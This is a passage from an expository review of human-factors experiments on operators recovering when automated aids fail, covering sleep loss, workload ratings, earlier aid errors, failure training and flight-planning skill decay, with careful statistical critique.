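The greatest obstacle is the number of crews needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average delay of 30 seconds in the earlier example, half of the 60-second standard deviation, researchers would need about 34 crews, each working under both of the conditions being compared. That is more than four times as many as Jamieson and Skraaning had. If the failure has to come as a surprise, each crew can experience only one, so researchers have to compare different crews. They would then need about 64 crews per condition to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, or 384 licensed operators in total for two degrees of automation.

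## Sleep loss, fatigue and workload before the failure

Nuclear plants and air traffic control centres operate through the night, so some operators will be short of sleep when an aid fails. Tired people do most tasks somewhat worse, with or without an aid. If sleep loss did extra harm to people who had been relying on a highly automated aid, designers would have a reason to automate less on night shifts.

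Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey looked for that extra harm in 2011 with the AutoCAMS spacecraft simulator. Thirty-two engineering students each worked a day session, from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and a night session, from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half of them did the night session first. They got up at 8 a.m. on the morning before the night session, so they had been awake for about 20 hours when it began and 24 when it ended. The experimenters excluded extreme evening types, who might have coped unusually well.

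Sixteen students had diagnosis support in both sessions, and the other sixteen had action implementation. The five blocks followed the same pattern as in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with students working manually only in the first and last blocks. No group worked manually in all five blocks.

The students were sleepier at night, rating their sleepiness at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.44 by day. Their reactions on a simple test slowed only from 293 to 309 milliseconds, so they were impaired but still capable.

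### Working with the aid at night

Students with action implementation identified faults as quickly at night as by day while they had the aid. Students with diagnosis support were slower at night in their first aided block and then caught up. Action implementation, the more automated aid, therefore protected better against sleep loss while it was working.

However, by day the students clicked on the communication link faster with an aid than without one (1.91 seconds against 2.01). At night, their clicks slowed as the session went on, even in the aided blocks, and they rated their effort higher. This fits a 1997 theory by Hockey, one of the developers of CAMS, that tired people protect their performance on their main task partly by working harder at it.

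The students checked diagnoses more thoroughly when tired, although the researchers had thought they might save effort by accepting them unchecked. At night they opened 97 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent by day, and took 22.7 seconds before sending a repair order, compared with 19.6.

That care helped when the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis, at the end of Block 4 in each student's second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day made a commission error by following it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. An exact test for small counts gives a p-value of about .04, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Among the students who saw it by day, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings for that fault, while those who rejected it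 had opened all of them.

Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the students checked more because they knew they were tired and wanted to avoid mistakes. They also suggest that checking may have been a way to stay awake during quiet work. If staying awake was the main reason, people on a busy night shift might not check as much.

### The return to manual work at night

In Block 5, students who had lost action implementation took longer to find faults and were worse at keeping the oxygen in range at night than by day. Students who had lost diagnosis support did no worse at night. Both groups had been awake equally long, so tiredness alone does not easily explain why only one did worse. The pattern suggests that sleep loss makes it harder to return to manual work after an aid has been carrying out the actions.

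The statistical support for this is weak. The relevant test is whether the day-night difference varied across the five blocks differently for the two groups. It gave p = .05 for fault identification time and p < .09 for oxygen control. The groups also differed in Block 2, while the aids were working, and that difference contributes to the same test. The researchers report no separate test of Block 5, although this experiment had more influence than any other on the meta-analysis of return-to-manual performance.

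A fairer test would compare each group's extra difficulty at night in Block 5 with that in Block 1, when everyone also worked by hand but the aid had not yet had time to affect them. A manual control group would also help, because sleepiness increased over the night and people who had kept the oxygen steady by hand since 4 a.m. might have been doing just as badly by the last block.

It is also unclear which skill suffered. In the later daytime experiment by Manzey and colleagues, users of action implementation had trouble with oxygen control but not with diagnosis. Here, users of that aid were also slower to find faults, which may account for their poorer oxygen control. Missed practice at diagnosis is an unlikely cause, because these students had checked nearly every diagnosis. They may have had too little energy left for a sudden increase in work, but their workload ratings do not support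 this explanation, because the ratings did not differ significantly between the two aids.

### Ratings taken minutes before a failure

Fatigue and workload also vary within an ordinary shift. Griffiths, Bowden, Wee and Loft tested whether these smaller changes predict how well someone will handle the next failure. They reported their first experiment in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022; in print 2024). In simulated air traffic control, 102 students used an aid that resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself but missed some. The students periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the aid.

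Such ratings can predict recovery in two ways. People who are generally more tired than others may recover worse than others, and any one person may recover worse when more tired than usual. A system that adjusts an aid during a shift needs the within-person kind of prediction, because it has to tell when a particular operator is at risk. Suppose an operator's workload ratings average 5 over the whole session and the last two before a failure are 6 and 7. The operator's workload is then above its usual level by

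(6 + 7) / 2 − 5 = 1.5 points

In the 2022 experiment, students whose trust rose above their own average took longer to resolve the next missed conflict, but only if their general level of trust was average or high. Among those with high trust, each one-point rise in trust was associated with a 9.8-second delay. By contrast, students who were generally less tired than the rest were 5.2 seconds faster for each one-point rise in fatigue. Workload did not predict resolution time.

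Griffiths and colleagues then tried to repeat these results in a 2025 experiment with 204 students. Half had the same aid and half had the less automated highlighting aid. The simulation paused every three minutes so the students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement in the task from 1 to 10. Each of the six missed conflicts came about three minutes after a pause, but only 6 of the 30 pauses preceded a failure, so a pause was a weak sign that a failure was coming.

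Four results held when the researchers analysed both aids together. All four concern whether students resolved a missed conflict at all. The statistical model estimates changes in odds, so the last column below shows what each change would mean for a hypothetical operator who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts.

| Rating before the failure | Odds of resolving the conflict | 80% becomes |
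|---|---|---|
| Workload one point above own average | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue one point above own average | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust one point above own average | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |
| Average fatigue one point above the other students' | Divided by 1.13 | 78% |

None of the ratings predicted how quickly students resolved the conflicts, and engagement predicted neither speed nor success. A student's average workload and trust did not help predict performance either.

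The degree of automation made no detectable difference to these relationships. A model that allowed the effects to differ between the aids fitted the data no better than one that did not. When the aids were analysed separately, users of the highlighting aid seemed more sensitive to their own state. A one-point rise in workload halved their odds of resolving a conflict and slowed them by 5.8 seconds, and a rise in fatigue also predicted more missed conflicts. Users of the more automated aid showed a smaller effect of workload and no effect of fatigue, but those with higher average engagement were faster, by 3.4 seconds per point. Given the model comparison, these separate results do not establish that fatigue matters only with the highlighting aid.

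### How far to trust the predictors

The 2025 experiment reproduced neither of the 2022 effects on response time, and it found an effect of workload that was absent in 2022. The trust results are the hardest to reconcile, because rising trust predicted slower recovery in 2022 but more successful recovery in 2025. Griffiths and colleagues now call the earlier result counterintuitive and suggest that trust rises as people learn to predict the aid's errors. They did not measure how well students could predict those errors, so this explanation is untested.

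They also consider whether the discrepancy could be explained by the extra hour of manual conflict judgements that only the 2025 students did beforehand. They think it could not, because users of the more automated aid recovered about equally well in both experiments. But similar average recovery does not show that fatigue and workload were related to recovery in the same way in both. The 2025 students reported more fatigue and higher workload, and the extra hour is an obvious possible reason.

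Chance could also explain some of these results. The combined analysis estimated three effects for each of four ratings on two outcomes, 24 in all. If none of the ratings mattered, about one of the 24 would still be expected to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. Four did, which is more than chance would usually produce, but any one of them could still be due to chance. The four may not be separate findings, because the researchers tested each rating in its own model and people who felt overloaded also tended to feel tired.

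Traffic might also explain the workload result. Students may have rated their workload higher when the airspace was busier, and a busy airspace makes a conflict harder to spot. The model accounted for differences in ability between students, but the published description mentions no adjustment for how hard each conflict was to spot. If traffic does explain the result, a count of aircraft might predict missed conflicts as well as the students' workload ratings do.

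Fatigue seems to have opposite effects in the two simulators. Sleep-deprived students in AutoCAMS were better at catching a wrong diagnosis, while tired students in the 2025 air traffic experiment missed more conflicts. A difference between the tasks could explain this. In AutoCAMS, an alarm sounded and a diagnosis appeared, so a tired student only had to decide to check it. In the air traffic task, nothing signalled that the aid had missed a conflict, so students had to keep searching. Students may find it easier to make an extra effort when there is something visible to check than when they are searching and usually find nothing.

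### Acting on a prediction

Griffiths and colleagues hope a workplace system could use such predictions to change the automation before a poor recovery. The system could hand part of the task back to an operator who is becoming disengaged from it, give an overloaded operator more help, or reschedule other work.

Their results do not yet show which of these to choose. The 2022 experiment suggests handing the task back when trust rises, but the 2025 experiment suggests that operators are better prepared than usual at those times. The choice is harder still when workload is high. More automation would relieve the operator now, but users of the more automated aid took longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. Less automation would keep the operator involved but add to an already excessive workload. Di Nocera also found that switching between degrees of automation can itself impair performance.

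The predictions would also trigger many changes for little benefit. Suppose a system makes 100 changes, each when an operator's workload is one point above average, and the aid fails after 20 of them, the same rate as after the pauses in the 2025 experiment. At that workload, the invented operator above would resolve 70 per cent of the 20 conflicts and miss 6, compared with 4 missed at normal workload. Even if every change returned workload to normal and had no side effects, the 100 changes would prevent only two missed conflicts. They would prevent far fewer in a workplace where the aid rarely fails.

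Ratings every three minutes would be a nuisance in a real control room, so some researchers use physiological signals instead. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested a system that estimated vigilance from brain activity recorded by scalp electrodes. Fourteen professional controllers each supervised two 45-minute simulations of highly automated traffic. In one, the system checked vigilance every five minutes and handed tasks back to the controller when vigilance had mostly been low.

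With this system, controllers showed low vigilance 39 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when the automation stayed fixed. They also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner. These results from professionals are encouraging, but the brain signal that triggered the change was also the main measure of its success. The researchers had no measure of how well the controllers did their job, and giving people something to do may well change their brain activity without making them better at taking over. The system also enlarged the controllers' sector, highlighted aircraft they had neglected and asked them questions about the traffic, so handing back tasks may not have caused the improvement.

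Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, explains that even a good forecast describes only what will probably happen if conditions stay the same, and an intervention changes those conditions. Vogl therefore argues that researchers should compare each intervention with a fixed aid and with deliberately doing nothing. The choice of signal also matters. In one experiment Vogl cites, heart rate triggered more changes of task allocation than performance did, and the benefits varied between tasks.

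Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a condition in which the automation changed at random times. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, had used a related design with 36 participants. One group did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control according to each person's brain activity. Another group was "yoked", which normally means that each member gets the same switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity.

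Researchers could test the proposal for return-to-manual performance by giving a third group an aid that never changes and then making the aid fail for all three groups. If the group whose own state triggered the changes recovered best, acting on the prediction would have helped. If the yoked group recovered equally well and both did better than the fixed-aid group, the benefit would come from occasional manual work, which a timetable could provide without sensors.

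## Operators who have already seen the aid fail

An operator's response to a failure may also depend on whether the aid has failed before. Researchers have mostly studied this by counting how many people follow an incorrect diagnosis from the aid. They have hardly studied whether an earlier failure helps people who then lose the aid altogether.

### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues compared three aids in AutoCAMS. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aids gave their only wrong one, and 18 of the 42 aided students made a commission error by following it. In the manual control group, which received no diagnosis, 13 of the 14 members identified the same fault correctly. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about .02.

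The manual group had more practice at finding faults alone, but that explains little of the gap. The aided students got about 84 per cent of their first diagnoses right in Block 1, before they had an aid. At that rate, about 35 of the 42 would have identified this fault unaided, but at most 24 did when the aid showed them the wrong answer.

Six students with diagnosis support made the error, as did seven with action advice and five with action implementation. Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots did worse after wrong information if the aid also recommended a response. There is no sign of that pattern here, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. All three AutoCAMS aids named the same wrong fault, so a student who accepted the diagnosis had already made the error before the aid offered any further help.

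Seven of these students had not opened all the gauges they needed to check the aid's diagnosis. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Overall, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as students who rejected it.

Students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down when the readings did not fit it, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. Over the previous three blocks, while checking 18 correct diagnoses, both groups had spent about the same time per reading, so their earlier pace did not predict who would miss the error.

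Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of these students looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed, and compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The timing is consistent with that explanation but cannot establish it. People probably slow down because they have noticed a contradiction, so the longer times mostly identify the students who noticed. The times don't show whether the others weren't paying attention, misread the gauges, or saw the contradiction and quickly dismissed it. The researchers ran a second experiment partly to find out.

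### Experience before the last failure

The second experiment used only action implementation and split 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. Two groups used the aid for one 30-minute block, in which it diagnosed five faults correctly, and the other two used it for four blocks, in which it diagnosed 20 correctly. In each pair, one group also saw the aid misdiagnose the first fault of the session. At the end, the aid gave all four groups a wrong diagnosis.

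*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the experiment, describes the preparation in more detail. The students spent about four hours learning to identify and manage seven faults by hand. On a second day they took a 45-minute practical test, and only those who passed could take part. They then practised briefly with the aid, which made no mistakes during practice. The experimenters warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it. They also told every group to expect five blocks, so that nobody would anticipate the end of the experiment.

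The researchers tracked trust and checking in the two groups that used the aid for four blocks. To disguise their interest in trust, they put the question about the aid among 18 questions about parts of the simulator. In the group that had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below where it had started. In the group that had seen the aid fail at the outset, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly but stayed below the other group's level until the final failure, when it dropped again, but by less than the first time. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one wrong one.

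The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not (p < .02), so they left about a third as many necessary readings unopened. This difference did not change significantly over the four blocks, even as trust recovered. The students may have formed a habit of checking. They may also have come to believe that the aid was usually right but still worth checking, in which case trusting it more would be no reason to check less.

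The final wrong diagnosis produced 11 commission errors:

| Earlier wrong diagnosis | Correct diagnoses before the last fault | Students who followed the last, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once. The researchers' chi-squared test gives p < .03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about .05. Seeing a failure plausibly helps, because the students who had seen one also checked more thoroughly, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

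Students who received more correct diagnoses from the aid were not more likely to follow a later wrong one. Manzey and colleagues had expected them to be, because each correct diagnosis would raise trust, higher trust would reduce checking, and the lack of bad consequences would reduce checking further. Trust did rise, but checking did not decline significantly. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the difference was three students and could easily be chance. Two hours may also be too short for carelessness to develop.

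The result is less applicable to real workplaces because the aid failed so early. Students saw it misdiagnose the first fault of the session, before they had settled into a routine with it. An operator who sees one error after two years of correct diagnoses has more reason to treat it as a one-off and may go back to old habits within days.

Wrong advice also misled far fewer students in the second experiment than in the first. Even among those who had not seen the aid fail, it misled 20 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the first experiment. The extra training day may be part of the reason, since everyone in the second experiment had shown in a practical test that they could handle faults by hand, while students in the first had passed only a written test. People who know well what each fault looks like should spot a mismatch more easily. The experiments also differed in other ways,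 including the aids they used, so this is only a possibility.

### Three reasons for following wrong advice

The simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. The experimenters then asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had checked and how the critical readings related to one another. They compared the answers with the record of mouse clicks and attributed each of the 11 commission errors to one of three causes.

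Incomplete checking accounted for six. These students had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the error.

Four students had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared, although the record showed that this student had opened both. Manzey and colleagues believe these four looked at the information without taking it in.

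Only one student discounted the evidence. This student checked everything and could report the contradiction, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. This large gap probably overstates how inattentive the students who accepted it were. A student who has just found a contradiction has a good reason to remember the reading that revealed it, whereas one who has just accepted a diagnosis has no such reason and may reconstruct the readings from the diagnosis. The fault named by the aid would have produced a standard nitrogen flow. The three students may have barely looked at the gauge, or they may have read it properly and later remembered what they expected to have seen. They may also have misread it because the diagnosis led them to expect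 a standard flow, which would be biased interpretation rather than inattention.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by sometimes hiding the gauges before students decide and asking them for the last reading. Students who had noticed the low flow would report it, whatever they then decided.

Different causes call for different remedies. A reminder to check might help the six students who left gauges unopened, but it would not help the four who opened them all and had followed their instructions exactly. An aid that required the operator to enter the critical readings before accepting a diagnosis might force more attention to them, though entering them would take up some of the time the aid saves.

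It is unclear which of these problems the early failure reduced, because Manzey and colleagues do not break the causes down by group. The failure made students open more gauges, and it may also have made them read the gauges more attentively.

### Failures during training

If one failure makes people more careful, trainers could stage one in a simulator before the aid goes into service. The same Berlin laboratory had already tested this idea with 24 participants. Half only heard that the aid might fail, while the other half also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

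The evidence that this training prevents errors is much weaker. About 21 per cent of participants, roughly five people, followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, which is too few to compare the two groups usefully. The experiment measured checking and the rejection of wrong advice, but not how well people manage faults after losing the aid.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested a different failure, in which the aid gave no alarm. They trained half of their 23 participants with an aid that missed two of ten faults. The other half trained with an aid that caught all ten, and were told only that failures were possible. In the test that followed, the aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

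Training with silent faults made people watch the system more closely when nothing seemed to be wrong. In the two minutes before a fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only heard a warning. At the first silent fault, 18 per cent of the trained group failed to respond before the system reached a highly critical state, compared with 80 per cent of the warned group. At the second silent fault the figures were 18 and 22 per cent, so the warned group had learned nearly as much from one real failure as the trained group had from training.

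None of this carried over to wrong diagnoses. The two groups checked diagnoses equally thoroughly, and 74 per cent of all participants followed the wrong one at the end. By then everyone had faced two faults in the test itself that the aid missed. They had apparently learned that the aid might miss a fault, but not that it might misidentify one. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

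Bahner and colleagues see some good in this, because operators should trust each function of an aid only as far as it is reliable. But trainers then have to include a failure of every function they are worried about. By the same logic, experiencing wrong diagnoses may do little to prepare operators for losing the aid completely.

A silent fault is more like a total failure than a wrong diagnosis is, because the operator has to find and handle the fault without help. But Bahner and colleagues measured only whether people noticed the fault in time, not how well they diagnosed it or controlled the cabin afterwards.

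A later process-control experiment with 45 participants compared misdiagnosed and missed faults after a longer gap. Each participant trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, tended to misdiagnose faults, or tended to miss them. A week later, they all worked for three hours with an aid that did both. They made far more errors by relying on the aid when it misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Participants who had trained with missed faults relied on the aid very heavily when it gave a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned to be wary when the aid reported no fault but to trust any diagnosis it gave. If so, training with one kind of failure could make people more vulnerable to another.

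Training had created differences in trust, but these disappeared during that three-hour test. In a related experiment with 40 participants, training had little lasting influence on behaviour either. They trained for three hours with an aid that was right either every time or half the time, then worked for two and a half hours with one that was right either every time or 60 per cent of the time. They could choose among six levels of automation, but most of them rarely switched and preferred a level that handled most of the task but left the decisions to them.

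The aid's reliability in training did not strongly affect performance or checking in the test. Its reliability during the test mattered more. People performed worse and felt less confident in themselves with the unreliable aid, and tended to check too little with the reliable one. With an average of ten people in each combination of training and testing, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of reliability in training. It measured how people worked with an aid of a given reliability, and the 45-person experiment measured how they coped with individual errors, so neither tested a total failure of the aid.

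Experience of a failure may matter mainly until the next one, which would help reconcile these results with the lasting effect in the 88-student experiment. Those students saw no further errors between the first fault and the last, so no later experience replaced what they had learned from the first. People who worked with an aid that was wrong 40 per cent of the time soon learned how unreliable it was, whatever their training. If so, training with failures should be most useful where the aid hardly ever fails, because operators there have no other way to learn. The lesson also has to last longest in those workplaces, but none of these experiments tested people more than about a week after training.

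Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, are more pessimistic. They conclude that automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own judgement, affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The claim about instructions fits the second AutoCAMS experiment, in which every student had heard a clear warning, yet a fifth of those without experience of a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. The claim about training is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but training can still make a difference, since a single failure changed how students checked for the next two hours.

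### Rejecting a diagnosis and making one

Operators who are better at rejecting wrong advice would not necessarily cope better without the aid, because the two tasks require different things. If the aid reports a leaking oxygen valve, an operator can reject that diagnosis by finding just one reading that a leak could not produce. If the aid fails completely, the operator must work out which of nine possible faults fits all the readings, then manage the repair by hand.

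Operators can also follow an aid's wrong diagnosis and still diagnose faults well without the aid. In the comparison of three aids, the aided students included 18 who had just followed the wrong diagnosis, yet as a group they diagnosed faults about as accurately in Block 5 as before they had an aid. Judging their diagnostic skill by counting commission errors would have greatly overstated how much they had lost.

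The 88-student experiment does not allow this comparison, because it ended with the last diagnosis. Of the students who had seen an earlier failure, 95 per cent rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with 80 per cent of the others. If, for example, 85 per cent of each group could have identified the fault alone, seeing the earlier failure would have raised the rejection rate by 15 percentage points but made no difference to performance without the aid.

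An earlier failure might still improve unaided work indirectly, since checking a diagnosis gives some practice at making one. But the early failure raised checking only from 92 to 97 per cent of the necessary readings, so the students gained little extra practice. It would help even less with controlling the oxygen by hand, because the aid kept carrying out the repairs for both groups. It might, however, make a sudden loss of the aid less surprising, so that operators realise sooner that they must work without it.

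Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated the two problems by studying first failures in which the aid gave either incorrect advice or none. To learn whether experience prepares people for both, researchers could show half the participants a failure beforehand, then compare the groups on each kind. They would also need a period without the aid that is long enough to measure manual performance. The comparison of three aids included such a period, but every aided student had seen the same wrong diagnosis just before it, so the study cannot show whether that experience made any difference.

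## Flight planning with and without manual practice between aided sessions

In most of the AutoCAMS, submarine and air traffic experiments, people learned the task, used the aid and lost it within a few days. Operators at work may use an aid for months and do the job by hand only occasionally. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, Volz and Dorneich (2020) spread their experiment over nine weeks and varied how often people worked by hand. Volz's master's thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018), gives the full results.

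### The task and the three groups

Fifty-nine undergraduates who had never planned a flight took part. They learned to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use to calculate headings, speeds, times and fuel. After a video and spoken instruction, they took a practice test, and an experimenter helped anyone who made mistakes. They had to complete the test without an error before starting the first session. The five sessions were two weeks apart, and 46 participants completed them all.

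Each session had two flights with three questions each, and only the numbers in the questions changed. In the first session, for example, the students planned a flight from Denver to Casper, Wyoming, on a course of 150°. The aircraft had an airspeed of 140 knots, and a wind of 40 knots blew from 40°. The students had to find the heading and ground speed.

The wind comes from 110° to the left of the course, so the pilot has to point the aircraft somewhat to the left to avoid drifting off to the right. The correction is right when the aircraft's sideways speed cancels the wind's:

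Sideways wind: 40 × sin 110° ≈ 37.6 knots

Correction: arcsin(37.6 / 140) ≈ 15.6°

Heading: 150° − 15.6° ≈ 134°

Part of the wind comes from behind and adds to the speed over the ground:

140 × cos 15.6° + 40 × cos 70° ≈ 134.9 + 13.7 ≈ 149 knots

The other two questions about this flight needed only multiplication. At a revised ground speed of 110 knots, a flight of two and a half hours covers 275 nautical miles, and at 8 gallons an hour it uses 20 gallons of fuel.

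The E6-B replaces the trigonometry with a procedure. The user sets the wind direction on a dial, marks the wind speed, turns the dial to the course and reads the answer off a grid. A user who forgets a step still gets an answer, and nothing on the device shows that the answer is wrong.

The aid was a tablet program that did the same calculations. Students chose a calculation from a menu and typed in the numbers. To prevent mistakes in using the device, written instructions named the menu item for every question. Students therefore didn't have to decide which calculation a question needed or carry it out. They had little to practise except copying figures, whereas users of the AutoCAMS aids could still practise diagnosis by checking the gauges.

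A manual group used the E6-B in all five sessions. An alternating group used it in Sessions 1, 3 and 5 and the tablet in Sessions 2 and 4. A tablet group used the E6-B in Sessions 1 and 5 and the tablet in Sessions 2, 3 and 4. The experimenters asked everyone not to practise at home and gave no feedback after any session.

### Accuracy, workload and time

The table shows the average share of correct answers.

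| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | .73 | .53 | .53 | .54 | .50 |
| Alternating | .75 | .90 (tablet) | .45 | .95 (tablet) | .47 |
| Tablet | .78 | .95 (tablet) | .97 (tablet) | .97 (tablet) | .37 |

One passage of the thesis gives .95 for the tablet group's first session, but that must be a mistake, because Volz reports an average decline of .40 for this group.

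The tablet group's accuracy fell by .40, twice the manual group's drop of .20 (p = .045), but the three groups did not differ significantly in the last session. The two results are compatible because the tablet group started five percentage points higher. Students were assigned to groups at random, so some of that head start was probably luck that would have disappeared with or without a tablet. The final gap of 13 points between the tablet and manual groups may therefore be a better estimate of what the tablet group lost by not working by hand. That gap is less than one question on the six-question test. Given the standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 points in the tablet group's favour to 33 points against it.

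The groups differed more clearly on the other two measures. Students rated their workload after each session on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was. In the last session, the tablet group's average was 5.7, significantly higher than the alternating group's 3.9 and the manual group's 2.6. The tablet group also took 10.1 minutes to answer the questions, compared with 6.8 for the manual group (p = .003).

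While students had the tablet, it raised accuracy by far more than its loss later cost them. In the middle sessions the tablet group got about 43 points more right than the manual group. Judged only by the average number of correct answers, the tablet would be worth having unless it were missing more than three-quarters of the time:

43 / (43 + 13) ≈ 0.77

This calculation treats all mistakes alike, which a pilot can't do. A wrong fuel figure on the day the tablet breaks could do far more harm than many small errors on ordinary days. But the calculation suggests that the sensible response to the decline is to keep the tablet and add some practice.

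### What the manual group lost without an aid

The manual group never used the tablet, but its accuracy still fell by 23 points, 20 of them by the second session. In a similar comparison in AutoCAMS, the manual control group improved.

The most likely reason is that the students had barely learned the procedure. All three groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong in the session after the practice test. Volz assumes that they had learned the procedure sufficiently because everyone passed that test, but the test was easier than it looks. On one of its two flights, the wind blew from directly behind the aircraft, so the heading needed no correction. A student could therefore pass after working out a single correction with an instructor nearby.

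Harder numbers in the second session do not explain the drop. For instance, participants had to calculate how much fuel an aircraft uses in an hour and a half at 6 gallons an hour, which is no harder than the fuel question in the first session.

Volz suggests that the lack of feedback contributed, and the completion times support this. The manual group's completion time fell from 12 minutes in the second session to 6.8 in the last, but its accuracy stayed at about a half. We'd expect this if many of the students were repeating the same mistakes more quickly, though they may also have become bored and hurried. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a wrong repair order left the alarm red, so students got feedback on every fault they handled by hand.

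### Time, manual attempts and the tablet

By the last session, the groups differed in how often they had worked by hand, how recently they had done so and how often they had used the tablet. The manual group had worked by hand four times, most recently two weeks earlier, and had not used the tablet. The alternating group had worked by hand twice, most recently four weeks earlier, and had used the tablet in two sessions. The tablet group had worked by hand once, eight weeks earlier, and had used the tablet in three sessions. The final scores alone cannot show which of these differences mattered.

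Comparing each group's second manual attempt removes one of them, because everyone had then worked by hand in exactly one earlier session.

| Second manual attempt | Weeks since the first | Tablet sessions in between | Accuracy | Workload | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual group, Session 2 | 2 | 0 | .53 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Alternating group, Session 3 | 4 | 1 | .45 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| Tablet group, Session 5 | 8 | 3 | .37 | 5.7 | 10.1 |

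The tablet group was no slower here than the others. In the last session, it was slow only compared with a manual group that had had three more sessions of practice, so its extra minutes seem to be due to missed practice.

Accuracy fell by about eight points with each doubling of the gap. Gradual forgetting would produce this pattern, but the numbers in the questions differed between sessions and the groups were small. Even the difference between .53 and .37 could conceivably be due to chance. Most of the loss seems to have come early, since all three groups started between .73 and .78 and the manual group lost 20 points in two weeks.

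The design cannot separate the effect of using the tablet from the effect of time without manual work, because students who went longer without manual work always had more tablet sessions in the meantime. Volz correctly concludes that the aid was not enough to maintain the skill, but by the same standard, neither was manual work without feedback.

Like the AutoCAMS comparison of three aids, the experiment lacked a group that did nothing between its first and last manual sessions. If such a group had scored above .37 in the last session, that would suggest the tablet had interfered with the skill. A lower score would suggest that typing in the figures had preserved some of it.

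The alternating group, which had one manual session in every two, was the closest to a practical policy. Its final accuracy was .47, close to the manual group's. *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (Volz, Yang and colleagues, 2016), an early report of the same experiment, ranks the alternating group's decline between those of the other two groups. That order is right, but the alternating group's decline did not differ significantly from either of the others. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points in final accuracy, an experiment would need about 70 students in each group, and this one finished with about 15.

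The questions also tested only part of what worried the pilots in Volz's preparatory interviews. These pilots said they let a program do the exact calculation and estimate the answer themselves, so that they notice when a mistyped figure has produced nonsense. The thesis concludes that both calculation and estimation deteriorated, but every question asked for a calculation, and the tablet never gave a wrong answer.

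### Retrieval as practice

Volz uses the testing effect to explain why the manual and alternating groups lost less. In memory research, people who try to recall something they have studied often remember it better later than people who study it again, apparently because the effort of recalling it strengthens the memory. Students had to recall how to set the E6-B in each manual session, but the tablet sessions required no recall.

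This could explain why the manual group's scores stayed flat after the second session, since retrieving the procedure every two weeks may have prevented further forgetting. This explanation fits the start of the experiment less well, because everyone retrieved the procedure six times in the first session and the manual group's accuracy was still 20 points lower two weeks later.

The experiment also had no group that studied the instructions again, so it lacks the comparison that defines the testing effect. Working with the E6-B exercises memory but also gives practice in handling the device, and either could have slowed the decline. Retrieval helps only if people recall the correct procedure. A student who recalled the wrong direction for the wind correction, and never found out, may have remembered that wrong direction better next time.

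Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, came closer to a direct test. They used a simulated waste-water plant that engineering students learned to start up within three or four minutes. In one study, the start-up was a fixed sequence of 13 steps. Another added steps that depended on the plant's temperature, and a third had students run two sequences side by side. Each study had 80 participants, and the analysis included the 226 across all three who reached a minimum output in training.

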